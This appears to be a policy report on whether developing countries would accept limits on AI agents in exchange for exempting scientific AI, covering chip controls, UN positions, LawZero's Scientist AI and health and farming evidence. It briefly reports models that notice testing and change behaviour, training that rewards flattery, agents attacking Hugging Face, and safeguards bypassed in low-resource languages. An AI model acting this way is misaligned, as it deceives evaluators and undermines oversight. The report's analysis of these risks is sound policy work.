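Governments disagreed about where to make the rules. According to the Chinese news report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), France's foreign minister urged states to write common rules within the UN, and said that AI should develop no faster than people's ability to understand and control its risks. Russia's representative wanted each state to decide on its own controls. Developing countries that ask for rules "under UN auspices", as Pakistan does, are closer to France on this than to Russia.

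### Why chip controls feed the suspicion

The United States has already tried the kind of restrictions Dar warned about. In January 2025, in the last days of Joe Biden's presidency, the US Commerce Department published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule. It sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners, such as Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, could import advanced AI chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could import almost none. All other countries faced caps, which were roughly 50,000 leading chips over about three years for a typical country. The rule also restricted exports of the parameters of the most capable closed models.

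No developing country was in the top tier. India, Brazil and nearly all of Africa were in the middle tier. The caps never took effect because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would withdraw the rule. One of its stated reasons was the harm to relations with dozens of countries demoted to second-tier status, and those countries had felt much the same about the rule. The withdrawal removed the caps, but it also showed how quickly one government could change the terms on which everyone else gets chips.

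The United States has since extended its controls to remote access, in which a company rents computing power in a data centre abroad instead of importing chips. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, advanced AI chips need a licence if they are used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). The rule targets China, but it also affects how developing countries can use data centres on their own territory, because a data centre in South-East Asia with large Chinese customers may now need a US licence.

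The record is mixed on whether safety is a pretext for holding other countries back. The United States, which controls the chips, is also the government most opposed to limiting the pace of AI development. Trump told the General Assembly that his government would accept no "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, Xinhua reports. His science adviser told the Council that rapid progress was no reason to pause. American officials have defended the chip controls mostly on grounds of rivalry with China, and rarely as a way to slow AI for everyone's safety.

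Still, Amodei supports both pacing and export controls, and a diplomat in Islamabad or Abuja has little reason to distinguish between them, since both would keep the same companies ahead. The controls also weaken the best answer to the entrenchment argument, which is that a ceiling lets followers catch up, because followers can do so only if they can buy the chips. If governments agreed to pace the frontier but kept the current export controls, the result would look much like the exclusion Dar described.

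### Where governments differ

Speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's debate, up from five four years earlier. Jahangir and Hendrix quote several developing countries whose positions differed noticeably. None of these governments was answering a question about limits on agents, so classifying their positions takes some judgement.

| Position on limits | Government | What its representative said |
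| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts them | Türkiye | An international convention on AI is "long overdue" |
| Accepts them | Brazil | Failing to regulate AI and big technology companies would be an unforgivable omission |
| Accepts them on conditions | Pakistan | Takes pacing seriously, but it "must not become a new form of gatekeeping" |
| Accepts them on conditions | Barbados | Every state must have had the chance to shape the rules |
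| Accepts them on conditions | South Africa | Africa must have a stake in shaping the rules |
| Accepts them on conditions | DR Congo | Developing countries should not simply receive norms that others wrote |
| No clear position | Bangladesh | Wants technology transfer, skills and affordable access |
| No clear position, but protective of national freedom | India | Each nation has a right to develop its own models |
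| Rejects them, at least when fear is the reason | Nigeria | "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia" |
| Rejects them | Argentina | Promises not to regulate pre-emptively |

In the passages quoted, Türkiye and Brazil asked for binding rules without making access a condition. Türkiye's president also signed the Call for Control. But neither leader said what the rules should forbid, and Brazil's president, Lula, was objecting to the power of large companies. He might support strict regulation of American technology firms and still oppose a worldwide limit on agents that also applied to Brazilian firms.

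Pakistan's position is the most developed. Dar said that humans must control how fast AI's capabilities grow and what kind they are, which comes close to endorsing pacing. In return he wanted universal participation under the UN, equitable access and no monopoly. A year earlier, Pakistan's defence minister had already told the Council that AI must not become a "technological monopoly" and that applications without meaningful human control "should be prohibited", according to APP's *At United Nations, Pakistan pushes for UN Charter‘s oversight of Artificial Intelligence*.

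But much of Pakistan's interest in restraint is military. The defence minister was speaking a few months after a conflict with India in which, he said, one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions against another for the first time. Pakistan returned to the subject in the Council in November 2026, asking for guardrails to curb an arms race and for humans to keep control of nuclear decisions, as Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026) reports. Scientific AI for hospitals and farms would not address these military concerns, and the UN's main AI texts exclude military systems.

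The main condition for Barbados, South Africa and DR Congo is that they help write the rules. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that because AI "will affect every State", every state should have the opportunity to shape its rules. DR Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Council that poorer countries must not end up as "mere users" of technology others have designed. If that is their complaint, giving them free foreign diagnostic software would not resolve it.

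The two African governments also connected AI to minerals. DR Congo's prime minister mentioned cobalt when she spoke about AI infrastructure and backed a proposed fund for capacity building. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, wanted more of Africa's minerals processed on the continent. Neither threatened to withhold minerals in the passages that Jahangir and Hendrix quote, but both brought up a resource that AI companies need. South Africa's president had already signed the Call for Control, so a government can make these demands and still support oversight.

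Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, warned that the digital divide could become an AI divide, but he did not mention limits in the quoted remarks. His government may be easier than most to win over with access, because it asked for access.

India's position is much less clear. Its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to its own models and "deployment strategies", which is hard to reconcile with a uniform limit on agents. India has also objected for decades to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons but denies them to others. But India does not oppose AI rules in principle. In *UNSC Open Debate on ‘Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security’*, the Indian official George (2025) told the Security Council that governance and standards should address risks and build trust as well as promote innovation.

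Nigeria's position is less absolute than its remark about paranoia suggests. The vice-president, Kashim Shettima, also admitted that AI could be used "to wage war". He compared it to a knife, which can kill in an attacker's hands and save a life in a surgeon's, according to NigerianEye's *AI safety, climate finance, UNSC seat… key takeaways from Nigeria’s UNGA address* (2026). On this view, governments should regulate what people do with AI and leave its development alone. The comparison works fairly well for a program that reads X-rays, but badly for agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, because agents, unlike knives, can act on their own.

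Shettima's remarks on climate in the same speech suggest that Nigeria might come to accept some limits on AI if they did not slow its development, though he did not say so. He rejected any trade-off between climate action and industrialisation, yet said Nigeria remained committed to the Paris Agreement and asked for technology transfer and finance as a matter of equity, not charity.

Argentina objects to the limit itself. President Javier Milei said that giving governments control over AI innovation meant giving some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create". He offered limited liability and tax incentives to companies operating with AI agents. Access to scientific AI would give him little reason to accept the limit, because he hopes to attract the activity it would restrict. Limits in other countries would also achieve less if agent developers could move to Argentina.

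Some governments distrust powerful companies but do not oppose limits. In the Council's 2025 debate, Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism", and Algeria's foreign minister said Africa refused to become a "lab rat" for testing AI. Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, recalled that Africans had suffered from earlier inventions such as gunpowder. He concluded that the world needed a governance framework to contain the harm from a few countries and companies "wielding such immense power". Fourteen months later, Sierra Leone joined the Paris Call.

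### Civil society

The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, two coalitions that speak for civil society groups in the South, are harsher than most governments. In a statement before the Geneva dialogue, they said that AI had consolidated "neocolonial structures of development" and that the emerging order "lacks legitimacy". They argued that communities in the South supply minerals, land, energy, water and badly paid labour to train models, but have no say over what companies build.

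The coalitions wanted the dialogue to end this "AI extractivism", deal with corporate impunity, design fairer rules for data and invest in public compute. None of these is a demand to slow frontier AI. But their fifth request, that governments apply the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, could shape a limit. Under this principle, which comes from climate negotiations, all countries share a duty, but those that did most to cause the problem and can best afford to act should do more.

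For AI agents, the principle could mean strict limits on the largest American and Chinese developers, and looser or later limits on everyone else. This would answer much of the entrenchment argument because it would slow the leaders first. But an AI company could avoid the strict limits by renting computers in a country with weaker rules, which is easier than moving a factory to escape climate rules. To prevent this, negotiators would need to apply the limit to the company, wherever it runs its models, rather than to the country.

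Other campaigners want a complete halt. The Business and Human Rights Centre lists a call for a moratorium from more than 60 organisations and experts, but doesn't show how many are from developing countries, so the call is poor evidence of what civil society in the South wants. The entrenchment argument also applies more strongly to a moratorium than to other limits.

### Public opinion

People in developing countries tend to be more hopeful about AI than people in rich ones. In a 2024 Ipsos survey cited in Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, 80% of respondents in Indonesia and 77% in Thailand thought that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands. An Indonesian politician who supported a slowdown would therefore be asking voters to wait for a technology that most of them see as beneficial on balance.

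People can be optimistic about AI and still want rules for it. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). In emerging economies, 57% were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones, but across all the countries 70% thought AI needed regulation.

Both surveys took place before the agents' attack in July 2026 and the calls for pacing that followed. In poorer countries, online surveys also tend to reach people who are more urban, better educated and better connected than the population as a whole. Farmers without electricity, whom a scientific-AI exemption is supposed to help, are unlikely to have answered.

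## What counts as scientific AI, and can it be kept apart from agents?

A government considering an exemption for scientific AI needs to know which systems the exemption would cover. Simple predictors, such as a program that identifies crop diseases, would be easy to separate from agents in law, but no major proposal would restrict them anyway. The general models and automated laboratories that do some of the most ambitious research are much harder to separate. The proposed Scientist AI would be both powerful and non-agentic if it worked as designed, but nobody has built it yet.

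### The Scientist AI design

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) define an agent as a system that combines intelligence, affordances (the ability to act in the world) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). Each of these comes in degrees. They argue that a system needs all three to pose a serious risk of escaping human control, so removing any one should prevent most of the danger. Their design removes goals and, in case that fails, also cuts affordances to almost nothing by limiting the system's output to a probability.

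The system has two main parts, a world model and an inference machine. The world model generates theories that could explain the data and weights each one by how well it fits the data and how simple it is. Each extra bit of information needed to state a theory halves its starting weight, so a theory 10 bits longer starts with about a thousandth of the weight. The inference machine answers a question by averaging the theories' predictions according to their weights. No computer could list every possible theory, so in practice a neural network would approximate this average.

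Several features should stop the system from acquiring goals. It has no memory of earlier questions, so it can't carry a plan from one answer to the next. Its training never rewards it for what happens after it answers. By contrast, companies train chatbots partly on whether people approve of their answers, which can reward flattery.

The developers would also label the training data to separate facts from claims. A chatbot learns by imitating human text, including text in which people lie or try to protect themselves. Scientist AI would record that a person wrote a sentence, then estimate whether the sentence is true.

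A prediction can affect events even if the system that makes it has no goals. If a ministry publishes a forecast of a grain shortage, people may hoard grain and cause the shortage. Bengio and colleagues would avoid this by asking the system for the probability of an event in an imagined world where its answer has no effect.

### A question about a malaria enzyme

Suppose a researcher asks how likely it is that a new compound inhibits an enzyme the malaria parasite needs. The data include published reports that similar compounds inhibit it. The system treats these reports as claims, and the world model comes up with two theories to explain them. (The numbers here are invented.)

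| Theory | Weight | Chance that the new compound works, if the theory is true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The similar compounds really do block the enzyme | 70% | 80% |
| They clumped together in the test tube and only seemed to block it | 30% | 10% |

The inference machine multiplies each weight by the chance beside it and adds the results, so its answer is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59, or 59%.

The system can also suggest which experiment would best distinguish the theories. Here, the researcher could repeat the old tests with a detergent that breaks up clumps. Suppose the similar compounds have a 90% chance of passing this test if the first theory is true, and a 10% chance if the second is. If they pass, the weight of the first theory rises to about 95%, and the answer to the original question rises to 77%. If they fail, the answer drops to 24%. A person still has to decide whether to run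 the test, and then run it.

Before releasing an answer, the system would estimate how much answering would raise the chance of harm. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The system estimates a 30% chance that its answer would lead to harm, so it withholds the answer. Answering the malaria question would probably add very little risk, so the researcher would get the number.

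### What LawZero has built

Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. That August, LawZero announced a grant from the Gates Foundation and named drug discovery as a possible use of Scientist AI (LawZero, 2025). *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero had about 40 staff by July 2026 (Patriquin, 2026). Nvidia donated computing resources to LawZero that same month (LawZero, 2026).

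Canada and Germany committed much more money in September, up to C$300 million, according to LawZero (2026). They will split the cost, according to AFP's *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

LawZero's main result so far is mathematical. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, consider all the predictors that training might produce and group them by how well they meet the training objective. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the chance of getting a dangerous one is no greater than the product of two numbers:

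- the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, before training favours some predictors over others
- the most that training could multiply that share.

To use invented numbers again, if at most one predictor in a million were dangerous and training multiplied that share by at most 100, the chance of getting a dangerous one would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, because a predictor would have to understate the danger consistently across many answers to cause a disaster, and nothing in its training rewards that. The argument is reasonable, but nobody has yet confirmed it in a working system.

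The proof also doesn't cover misuse, agents that people build on top of the predictor, or errors that result from too little data. Such errors could be a particular problem in poor countries, where researchers have often collected less data on local diseases and crops. The step that separates facts from claims exists only as a list of requirements, without a finished algorithm.

LawZero has also run experiments on existing open-weight models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence that was. All the models easily identified it, often with perfect accuracy. The researchers discuss whether models might use such signals to notice when they are in training, which would matter for safety because they could then behave differently during training. But these were ordinary language models,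 and LawZero does not appear to have published any test results from a working Scientist AI.

LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, Be Giant reports. They will first be used to monitor other companies' AI systems and block harmful actions. Patriquin found that LawZero had not decided what it would eventually sell. So if governments agreed on an exemption next year, the Scientist AI available would at best be a tool for supervising agents, which would be of little use to a malaria laboratory.

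### The three things an exemption might cover

Besides Scientist AI, an exemption could cover task-specific predictors or general models that people use for science.

| Kind of system | Example | Does it exist in late 2026? | Would a limit on agents restrict it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task-specific predictor | A program that predicts protein structures | Yes | Almost certainly not |
| General Scientist AI | LawZero's design | No | Not if it works as intended |
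| General model used for science | GPT-6.2 designing proteins | Yes | Quite possibly, because the same model can run agents |

Scientists have long used task-specific predictors in biology, chemistry and physics. Bengio and colleagues cite protein folding as the best-known case and argue that such narrow systems may be enough for much scientific work, because most research stays within one field.

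But general models have begun to do specialised work such as protein design, for which scientists have mostly used specialised software. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that 35 of 322 proteins designed with GPT-6.2, or about 11%, attached to their targets in laboratory tests (Linford, 2026, *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab*). OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) describes rapid growth in researchers' use of the company's general models to work on open problems and interpret data. R&D World reports that Google has published its AI Co-Scientist in *Nature* and added it to Gemini for Science, a set of research tools.

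An exemption is worth most to a country when it covers something the limit would otherwise take away. Exempting task-specific predictors would mainly give legal certainty, because these programs are lawful now and would very likely stay lawful anyway, so a diplomat could fairly object that it is no concession. Exempting general models would be a concession, but it could also allow many of the agents the limit is supposed to stop.

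### Four ways to draw the line

Legislators could define the exemption by a system's intended use, design, measured autonomy or training compute. The table applies each test to four cases: a protein-structure model, a program that identifies crop diseases from photographs, a chatbot that answers nurses' questions, and a laboratory where AI chooses experiments and robots carry them out.

| Test | Protein-structure model | Crop-disease classifier | Chatbot for nurses | Automated laboratory |
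| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intended use | Exempt | Exempt if applied science counts | Exempt only if health care counts | Exempt |
| System design | Exempt | Exempt | Probably not exempt | Not exempt |
| Measured autonomy | Exempt | Exempt | Depends on what evaluators test | Not exempt if it runs for long without approval |
| Compute threshold | Exempt | Exempt | Depends on the underlying model | Exempt if the underlying model is small |

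**Intended use** is the easiest test to write. The European Union's AI Act already exempts AI systems that developers make solely for scientific research and development. But because computer science is a science, a company that trained an agent to do AI research could claim this exemption and escape a speed limit like Amodei's. To prevent this, legislators would have to exclude AI research explicitly. That might also exclude one of the uses Bengio and colleagues foresee for Scientist AI, helping people build more capable AI safely.

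**System design** concerns what the system is rewarded for in training and what it is able to do. A regulator could start from Bengio and colleagues' definition of agency, but would need to consider goals, intelligence and the ability to act together, because a test for goals alone would flag some harmless programs. In their view, a classifier trained only to match its probabilities to the data has no goal, but one whose training objective gives double weight to a particular category has a preference. The developers of a crop-disease program might add such a weight because a missed disease can destroy a farmer's harvest. The program would still be harmless, since it can only label photographs.

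By that test, the nurses' chatbot is a borderline case, because its training probably gave it something like goals but it can only produce text. The automated laboratory is clearly an agent, though perhaps an acceptable one. Bengio and colleagues cite robotic drug discovery as an example of a narrow agent that might be safe if its knowledge and actions stay within its field.

To apply **measured autonomy**, evaluators give a system tasks and see how much it can do without help. The evaluation group METR, for example, measures tasks by how long they would take a human expert, then estimates the length at which an AI system fails half the time. Such testing catches agents that a company has mislabelled, but the result depends on the tools that evaluators attach. A model that would score low as a chatbot that only answers questions might score very high with a web browser and a code editor.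 Some models can also tell when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Testing requires skilled staff, whom many health ministries don't have.

A **compute threshold** is simple to state, and regulators can often estimate training compute. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Crop-disease classifiers and most protein-structure models use far less. But compute is a poor guide to agency, because a small model can control laboratory robots and a large one may only answer questions. A fixed threshold also allows more capable models over time, as developers learn to get more capability from the same compute.

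All four tests can accommodate the protein model and the classifier, so legislators could exempt such programs by category. For general models, measured autonomy seems the best main test, provided evaluators test the whole product with its tools. A compute threshold could help decide which models need testing. A supplier could lose the exemption if it sold the product for another purpose.

Under these rules, a company could supply the nurses' chatbot from its own servers without tools for taking action. An open-weight version would be harder to exempt, because anyone could add the tools.

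The automated laboratory would probably need a licence that requires a person to approve each batch of experiments. Some companies already separate the model from the equipment. R&D World reports that at Potato, a language model proposes ideas and interprets the literature, while fixed code handles the liquids and the layout of the equipment. Potato does this mainly for accuracy, because a small error in a liquid's volume can ruin an experiment. The separation would also give an inspector an obvious point at which to require approval.

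### Turning a predictor into an agent

Even a perfect predictor can become part of an agent. A short program could list possible actions, query the predictor for how likely each one is to achieve some goal, carry out the most promising one, and include the result in the next query. With 10 options at each step, a 20-step plan would take only 200 queries. The predictor would not change, since the surrounding program would supply the goal, the memory and the actions.

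Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this in both papers. LawZero is even working on agentic extensions, which its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls "precisely the directions of current research". LawZero wants to build safer agents, with a guardrail that checks each action, but a less careful developer could leave the guardrail out.

One reply is that the law can treat the predictor and the program around it as a single system. The predictor would be exempt when it answers a scientist's questions, but anyone who connected it to such a program would be operating an agent and would have to obey the limit. This should work fairly well for large companies, which regulators can inspect and fine, but much less well for someone who runs a downloaded model in private.

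Suppliers could instead keep the predictor on their own servers, where they could look for long chains of linked questions and cut off suspicious users. This would be the safest way to supply a capable general predictor, but it would also give developing countries the least ability to adapt it.

This objection mostly doesn't apply to task-specific predictors. Running a protein-structure model in a loop produces a system that searches for proteins. It can't write software or break into a database, because the model contains no knowledge of either. An exemption could therefore let countries download and modify most narrow models without creating general-purpose agents.

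### Research that agents already do

A limit on agents could also stop some of the science that the exemption is meant to protect. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes "AI Scientists", systems that researchers connect to automated laboratories. These systems propose hypotheses, design and run experiments, process the results and start again. They are almost the opposite of Scientist AI, despite the similar name.

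Rowstron and Chadha work at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which has built an AI Scientist called Albert. Albert uses several agents, according to ARIA's *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (2026). An "Explorer" makes first observations with laboratory tools, a "Theorist" proposes hypotheses and experiments, and a "Director" picks the hypothesis to test next. Albert also logs its actions and stores what it has learned. It has the memory and freedom to act that Bengio and colleagues want to leave out, so a strict limit on agents could forbid a similar system for malaria research.

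Bengio and colleagues reply that research doesn't need an agent. Their system would suggest the most informative experiments, as in the malaria example, and people would carry them out. How much this slows research depends on the field. If a scientist takes a day to approve each experiment, each round takes about 7% longer when the experiment itself takes two weeks, but 25 times as long when a robot or a simulation could finish it in an hour. Approving experiments in batches would recover some of the lost time, but only when later experiments don't depend on earlier results.

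So the exemption would protect slow biological and medical research better than it would protect research on computers. A day's delay would matter little to a clinical trial, which can take years. But work that agents don't do falls to human scientists, and poor countries have fewer of them. An African institute with three malaria researchers might gain more from an agent than a large American university would, if it could afford one.

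### Misuse of biological models

People can misuse an AI system even if it has no goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues accept that someone could use Scientist AI to design weapons, and they say that preventing this would take laws and security measures as well as technical safeguards. Some task-specific models carry the same risk. Being narrow makes a biological model much less dangerous as an agent, but it does little to prevent misuse, because the model's speciality may be exactly what a misuser needs.

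Regulators have sometimes set stricter rules for biological models than for others. In 2023, a US executive order required developers to report general models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, but for models trained mainly on biological sequences the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. (Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.) A blanket exemption for science would instead give biological models looser rules than general models.

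Most biological models probably carry little risk, so governments could exempt all but the few most capable of causing harm. Approved researchers could still use those few under supervision. Developers could also leave data on dangerous pathogens out of training, and companies that synthesize DNA could screen orders. None of these measures is complete. Users can retrain an open-weight model on the missing data, and a guardrail that blocks dangerous questions may also block a scientist studying an outbreak.

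The exceptions would cause political trouble too. If officials in Washington or Brussels decided which biologists in Lagos or Karachi could use the best models, Pakistan would have good reason to call this the gatekeeping it warned about in September. The restrictions would also affect medicine, where the exemption is supposed to do the most good. The body that decides who gets access would need to include scientists from developing countries before it drew up the list of restricted models.

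## Would permitted scientific AI meet needs in health and agriculture?

In November 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on how countries can build AI capacity. It found documented benefits from task-specific AI in health and agriculture, according to the UN Innovation Network's summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. An exemption for scientific AI would keep nearly all such tools legal, so it could meet some needs. But researchers have found it easier to show that the tools are accurate than that they help patients or farmers. The health tool tested in the best trial also runs on a general-purpose model, which the exemption might not cover.

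### The Panel's brief

The Panel described three routes to AI capacity: using existing systems, adapting open models, and building new ones. It argued that countries can benefit from narrow systems and adapted open-weight models, while the economy-wide gains from frontier models "remain uncertain" (quoted in Xinhua, *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity*, 2026). Xinhua paraphrased the Panel as saying that countries can "sidestep many AI risks" if they take this approach and ensure that frontier models have effective guardrails.

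The Panel did not endorse a scientific-AI exemption, though supporters of one will like what it said about narrow systems. Its mandate doesn't allow it to prescribe policy, and it offered narrow systems as one option among several. A country could follow its advice and still buy any frontier model on the market. Bengio, one of the Panel's two co-chairs, has an obvious interest in non-agentic AI, but he is only one of 40 members.

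In its preliminary report in July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) described how AI had helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, which damages the retina and can cause blindness. The Panel credits the screening and an existing care network, which made sure patients got treatment, with saving the sight of thousands. It also reports that an assistant built for a national health app was 93% accurate at first-line triage, compared with 85% for a similar foreign product.

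Language is the main technical limit. Boechat (2026) reports in *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* that models do considerably worse in many African languages than in English or French. According to UNIN, users can also bypass safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. This is a serious problem for a chatbot that advises patients in Hausa. It matters much less for software that reads X-rays, although someone still has to explain the result to the patient.

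Boechat also gives the Panel's figures on use. Between April and June 2026, 28.8% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI, compared with 16.2% in the Global South. About two billion people, or 24% of the world's population, were still offline. But these figures are a poor guide to the use of task-specific tools, because a farmer who gets an AI rain forecast by text message may never have used a chatbot or the internet.

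### An AI aid for clinicians in Nairobi

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. In Kenya, clinical officers, who train for three years and then do an internship, provide much of the primary care. Penda Health, a private network of clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult to check their work.

When a clinical officer finishes typing in a section of a patient's electronic record, the software sends the notes and a summary of Kenyan guidelines to a general language model. The model returns a green, yellow or red signal, with a reason and an action to consider. The officer must acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but makes every decision. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy who came in with a fever and a stuffy nose. A yellow alert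 prompted the officer to check his heart, and she heard a sign of a congenital defect, which a specialist confirmed.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, with and without an AI decision-support tool. Independent physicians who reviewed records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the tool. That is about one diagnostic error avoided for every 18 visits. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

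Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model the tool used, and others worked for Penda. The reviewers judged care from the written record, and because AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care.

In a later randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and checked whether treatment had failed within 14 days. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

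Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool. The adjustment probably mattered because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics, with one clinic supplying 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the control group's. The plausible range was from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 to one more, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a small one.

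Experts who reviewed clinicians' notes from 2,000 visits were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had AI Consult. The model cost about four cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. These figures exclude the cost of building the software and training staff.

Many clinicians didn't follow the advice. Experts rated 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, but clinicians fully followed only about 20% of them and partly followed another 57%. The experts thought 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified. A more capable model would not solve this problem by itself.

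The safety evidence is mostly reassuring. The researchers found no serious harm attributable to the tool, but the trial was too small to detect rare harms. An earlier version did worse. Penda audited 100 cases and found no unsafe advice, but when physicians later reviewed 1,469 records from 2024 for *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues), they found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of them. A supplier's audit of 100 cases is therefore not enough for a health ministry to rely on.

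The trial took place in urban private clinics that already had high standards. In 2019 and 2020, Penda had introduced non-AI reminders based on simple decision trees, alongside other efforts to improve quality. Its clinicians' adherence to guidelines rose from the national baseline of 40% to over 90% within a year. AI Consult might help more in a public clinic that starts from a lower standard, or less if staff there have no computers and too many patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors and a member of the UN Panel, told epocrates that it is "much more challenging" to turn better decisions into measurable benefits for patients. In its July report, the Panel had said that studies in Kenya demonstrated "improved outcomes" from such tools, which is a stronger claim than this trial supports.

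AI Consult is general but not agentic, because it can only give advice. An exemption could cover it on the same conditions as the nurses' chatbot. A limit on new agents would probably not affect the version in the trial, because it used GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

### Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

Many Indian farmers plant when the monsoon arrives. If they plant after a first burst of rain and a long dry spell follows, the seedlings die and they have to buy seed again. In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent 38 million farmers forecasts of when continuous rain would begin in their area.

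The forecasts combined two AI weather models with a statistical model. Developers train AI weather models on decades of past weather data, usually to reduce the average error across the whole globe. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) explains that the rainfall data used in training has known flaws. Good global scores therefore did not guarantee that the models could predict the Indian monsoon, so the researchers tested them on that task first.

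The statistical model estimates what a farmer would expect from past years, then updates the estimate as the season goes on. Suppose, for illustration, that the rains have started in the first week of June in 20% of years, the second week in 30%, the third in 30% and the fourth in 20%. If the first week stays dry, the chance that they start in the second week rises from 30% to 30/80, or about 38%. The researchers blended this estimate with the AI forecasts. According to *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, the blend was more accurate at longer lead times than any of its parts or any average of several models.

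In the system's first year, the monsoon stopped moving north for 20 days in early summer, and the model predicted the pause, according to *Pioneering AI-powered weather forecasting for 38 million Indian farmers* by Precision Development, which worked on the messages. The account also quotes Michael Kremer, an economist at the University of Chicago, which led the work of choosing the models. He estimates that the forecasts probably earn farmers over $100 for every dollar the government spends, though this is not a measured effect.

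Trials of other forecasts, summarised in the Innovation Commission's *Weather Forecasts* (2025), have had mixed results. In one, farmers who had expected a shorter season than forecast planted more land, added new crops and spent 34% more before harvest, while those who had expected a longer season cut back. Farmers in Colombia who received forecasts and prices by text message spent about $103 less on labour, but the estimate is imprecise. In the Indian state of Maharashtra, similar messages did not change farmers' behaviour.

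Text messages are so cheap that they can pay off even if most farmers ignore them. If a season of messages cost 10 cents per farmer, and one farmer in 50 earned $50 more by planting at the right time, the average gain would be $1 per farmer, ten times the cost. The effects would have to be ten times as large to match Kremer's figure, but the programme could be well worth running without matching it.

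The forecasts are closer than a foreign chatbot to what the Group of 77 asks for, because Indian institutions had a large part in the work. Researchers from IIT Bombay and the Indian Institute of Science helped evaluate the models, according to the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*.

The Chicago researchers now have Gates Foundation money to test models for East and West Africa, and they expect 30 countries to benefit in all, according to *India's AI monsoon predictions inspire investment*. India had long rainfall records to test the models against and a ministry that could reach tens of millions of farmers by phone. Countries with few rain gauges will find it harder to check whether a forecast works locally.

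### X-rays for tuberculosis and chatbots for farmers

Since 2021, the World Health Organization has recommended software as an alternative to human readers for screening chest X-rays for tuberculosis in people aged 15 and over. The software scores each image, and people who score above a threshold then have a laboratory test. This is useful where radiologists are scarce and laboratory tests are expensive.

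The WHO's minimum target for a test of this kind is to flag 90% of people who have tuberculosis and clear 70% of those who don't. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 20 have the disease. Software that just met the target would flag 18 of them and wrongly flag 294 others. The clinic would then run 312 laboratory tests instead of 1,000 and miss two patients. The 18 patients flagged would still need test supplies, months of drugs and someone to check that they took the drugs.

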